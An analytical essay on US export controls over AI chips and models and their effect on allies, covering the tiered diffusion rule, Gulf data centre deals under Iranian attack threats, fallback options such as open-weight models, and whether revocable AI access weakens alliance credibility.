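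While the United States was asking allies to give up sales to China, it was also threatening tariffs on their chips. In 2025 the European Union obtained a promise that any US tariff on its chips would not exceed 15 per cent. South Korea obtained terms no worse than those of other large chip exporters, which in practice meant Taiwan. Japan pledged $550 billion of investment in the United States and South Korea $350 billion, as part of wider deals that also lowered tariffs on cars and other goods. These governments were making concessions to the United States in return for tariff relief, rather than receiving compensation from it for helping with the controls.

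### Sorting partners into tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Most other countries had a cap on the total processing performance they could import through 2027:

790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Individual companies in the middle tier could obtain more chips by meeting security standards. The aim was to prevent smuggling and keep the largest data centres in countries Washington trusted.

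The rule also divided America's alliances. Of the 31 other members of NATO, only 12 were in the top tier. The remaining 19, including Poland and the Baltic states, were in the middle tier, alongside countries that had no alliance with the United States. The middle tier also included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, although the EU is a single market. A Polish company would have faced a limit that did not apply to a German competitor.

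The rule did have one advantage over the June 2026 order, in that governments could read its criteria and had months to respond before the main obligations began. The June order gave foreign users no notice, and Washington published no conditions that an ally could meet to regain access.

Washington went back to treating some partners less favourably than others with the November 2026 rule, which requires licences for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, including Thailand, a treaty ally. The rule exempts American companies, so most of the burden falls on local cloud companies, which may lose some business to American ones. The scale of smuggling through South-East Asia may well justify the rule. But the five governments have lost part of an industry they wanted, and the exemption makes it easy for them to suspect a commercial motive.

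### Pax Silica and the offer of an American package

The United States also tries to attract partners with benefits. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Members promise to coordinate investment and reduce excessive dependence on any one supplier. The declaration is not binding and does not guarantee members chips or models.

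Membership gave Singapore little protection. Eleven months after it signed, Washington put it on the list of places with a high risk of diversion. Malaysia, which had promised in an October 2025 trade agreement to cooperate with American export controls, went on the same list. Partners may conclude that cooperating doesn't protect them from new restrictions. Washington could reply that it would have treated them more harshly if they hadn't cooperated, but no one can check that.

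A separate programme, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes exports of complete American AI packages. A package can include chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and federal lenders can help finance it. A country that buys one gets working AI quickly and has little reason to turn to Huawei, but it also comes to depend on American companies at every layer. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that buyers should ask for enforceable guarantees of continued access as part of the deal. After June 2026, that seems a reasonable concession for Washington to make, because a buyer that fears being cut off will want to keep a second supplier.

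Many countries already depend on American companies for what they call sovereign AI, meaning AI under their own national control. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 CNAS index that found that about 70 per cent of such projects have a foreign partner and that four-fifths of those partners are American.

### Gulf data centres and the war with Iran

The Gulf states have accepted the clearest bargain. The United Arab Emirates agreed to American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans 2.2 gigawatts on similar terms. *Follow the Money* (Skipper, 2026) puts the cost of one gigawatt at $35 billion to $60 billion, so the Emirati campus could cost $175 billion to $300 billion.

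Washington releases the chips in stages. In November 2025 it approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for HUMAIN and the same number for G42, the main Emirati AI company. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, G42's share would use 70 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of the planned campus's power capacity. Before each further approval, Washington can check whether the UAE is keeping its commitments.

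The war with Iran showed the risk the host takes on in return. In early March 2026 Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. These were ordinary cloud data centres, not the new AI campuses. The strikes disrupted two of Amazon's three groups of data centres in the UAE. Cloud customers commonly keep copies of their work in a second group nearby, assuming that two will not fail at once.

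In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. If an Iranian attack drone costs $35,000, a gigawatt of data centre costs about a million times as much. The owners can restore software and data from copies abroad, but they can't move the chips, power lines or cooling equipment during a war.

The data centres may bring the Gulf states and Washington closer, because American companies own or use much of what Iran could hit. But the United States had helped to start the war, and American data centres gave Iran more targets in countries that had not chosen it. An American promise to host AI in the Gulf is therefore worth much more if it comes with air defences. The attacks also give American companies a reason not to put too much of their compute in one region.

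### What could an ally do?

The June outage did limited damage. Even a country with no substitute would lose only about 5 per cent of a model's annual value in a 19-day outage (19/365). A country that switched permanently to a model 10 per cent less useful would lose about twice as much every year. By this estimate, keeping American models and paying for a fallback makes sense. The main danger is a longer cut-off, or one during a cyber attack.

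| Option | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Mostly diplomatic concessions | Washington could break its promise |
| Open-weight models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Usually months behind the best models |
| A shared centre with 100,000 chips | $3 billion to $5 billion | Still needs imported chips |
| A national frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Few countries have the staff, power or money |
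| Threats to withhold tools or memory | Lost sales and American retaliation | Slow to take effect |

The costs of domestic systems and large chip clusters are Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates.

**Guaranteed access** would be the cheapest protection if it worked. Geist wants a legal assurance that Canadian companies will face the same security tests as American ones or, failing that, priority over other allies. But allies that compete for priority weaken their joint bargaining position. Woodward and Rogoyski would ask for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, and exemptions for allied cyber defenders. Washington could gain from such a promise, because a dominant supplier that limits its own power keeps more customers. Allies would still have to trust the promise in an emergency, though, when American officials would be under the most pressure to break it.

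**Open-weight models** are the best fallback for most governments. Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 AI chips. At about $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, the smallest recommended installation would cost about $3.2 million, and a national service would need many. Routine work such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code doesn't need the best model available, but finding new flaws before an attacker does might require it.

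But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next generation. In July 2026, Washington was also reported to be considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which drew protests from 179 technology founders and companies and, separately, from a coalition that included Microsoft and Nvidia. A government can protect itself against both risks by storing the weights and owning enough chips to run them, but the stored model will fall further behind newer models each month.

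The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that countries that fear being cut off from American AI may turn to Chinese AI. CEPA, another Washington think tank, believes that European and Asian customers are already looking for alternatives. Neither shows that an allied government has replaced an American model with a Chinese one because of the June order. A European defence ministry would also have security objections to Chinese software.

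**Training a frontier model** is beyond almost every ally. A single large training run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If the cost then grew 2.4-fold a year, its average rate since 2016, a run in 2030 would cost about $14 billion (2.4³ ≈ 13.8). A country that trained one model and then stopped would soon be using an outdated one. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts.

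By pooling resources, European countries could get closer to this scale. Seven European gigafactories would together have about 700,000 processors, while a single American site, Colossus 2, has about 550,000. But the European processors would serve many countries and purposes, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry does.

Private savings could pay for more than governments can. Skipper points out that Australia's pension funds manage over $2.5 trillion. Two per cent of that would be $50 billion, enough for about one gigawatt of AI data centres. The NATO Innovation Fund, which invests on behalf of 24 allies, has about $1.2 billion. But pension trustees need a return, and AI chips lose value quickly. The United States, Japan and Australia began trying to finance infrastructure together in 2018, but they struggled to pool money or agree on projects.

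**Allies' own chokepoints** are less powerful than they appear. ASML could stop delivering the machines that every leading chip factory needs, but factories would keep the machines they already have, so a Dutch embargo might take a year or more to affect the supply of AI. Washington, by contrast, can shut off a model in an afternoon. It could also retaliate immediately against a Dutch embargo, because ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego. A South Korean embargo on memory would work faster, because every new AI processor needs memory, but it would hurt South Korea's two largest chip companies at once.

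Such threats are more useful for getting Washington to negotiate. Washington would find it hard to dismiss a joint Dutch, Japanese and Korean demand for guaranteed access, because it needs all three countries to maintain its controls on China. They have not made such a demand, perhaps because each also wants American protection and hopes to get better terms by negotiating alone.

### Does revocable AI make a defence guarantee less credible?

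The United States could restrict a model and still defend an ally. Political scientists disagree about how much governments infer from each other's past behaviour. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat or promise mainly by the other side's present power and interests. If Press is right, an order about Anthropic's models gives allies almost no evidence of whether American troops would fight for Estonia.

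A government that does learn from such episodes should ask how much more likely they would be if the United States were unreliable. Suppose an ally is 90 per cent sure of American protection. It thinks a reliable United States would have issued the June order with a probability of 50 per cent, and an unreliable one with a probability of 60 per cent. Its confidence should then fall only slightly:

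(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 88 per cent

The refusal to exempt Britain is stronger evidence, because a reliable ally had less reason to refuse. If the two probabilities were 30 and 60 per cent, confidence would fall from 90 to about 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Christakis's question about motive matters. Allies can learn more from the events of January 2026, when President Trump threatened eight European members of NATO with tariffs in an attempt to obtain Greenland, then withdrew the threat. That dispute was about an ally's territory, which a defence guarantee is supposed to protect.

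AI that the United States can revoke weakens an ally's ability to fight without American approval more than its ability to fight alongside American forces. In a joint war, Washington has strong reason to keep the models running. The danger arises when the ally wants to keep fighting and Washington wants it to stop. In March 2025, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate, and Ukraine also lost access to some American satellite images. An army that chose its targets with a model on American servers could face the same pressure.

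An adversary such as Russia might fear European forces less if it thought a quarrel between Europe and Washington would leave them without working software. Military headquarters can guard against this fairly cheaply by running a capable open-weight model on a few servers of their own. Replacing American satellites, aircraft and missile defences would take far longer, so AI is a small part of Europe's military dependence on the United States.

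The opposing view is that shared dependence holds allies together. American AI companies need Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese chemicals and foreign customers, so Washington can't cut its allies off for long without hurting its own industry. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI. The controls ended about two weeks later. Dependence also gives each ally a reason to stay in the group that restricts sales to China. If Europe had its own complete supply chain, it might sell to anyone. Duplicating American AI would also use money that Europe could otherwise spend on ammunition.

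Past disputes suggest that allies can build alternatives and remain allies. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile Britain had planned to use as the basis of its nuclear force. Britain accepted continued dependence on the United States and obtained the Polaris submarine missile instead, under a formal agreement later extended to Trident. France insisted on having its own missiles and left NATO's military command in 1966, but it stayed in the alliance.

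Satellite navigation followed a similar course. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it in a crisis, so Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo. Washington objected at first, but in 2004 the two sides agreed to make their signals work together, and many phones now use both. A European AI system that ran alongside American models could be as compatible with NATO as Galileo is, although it would need constant spending to keep up with them.

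Mutual dependence protects some allies much better than others. The Netherlands and South Korea supply things that American AI companies can't replace, so they have some means of responding if the United States cuts off their access to American models. Poland relies on American troops as well as American models and has nothing comparable to withhold.
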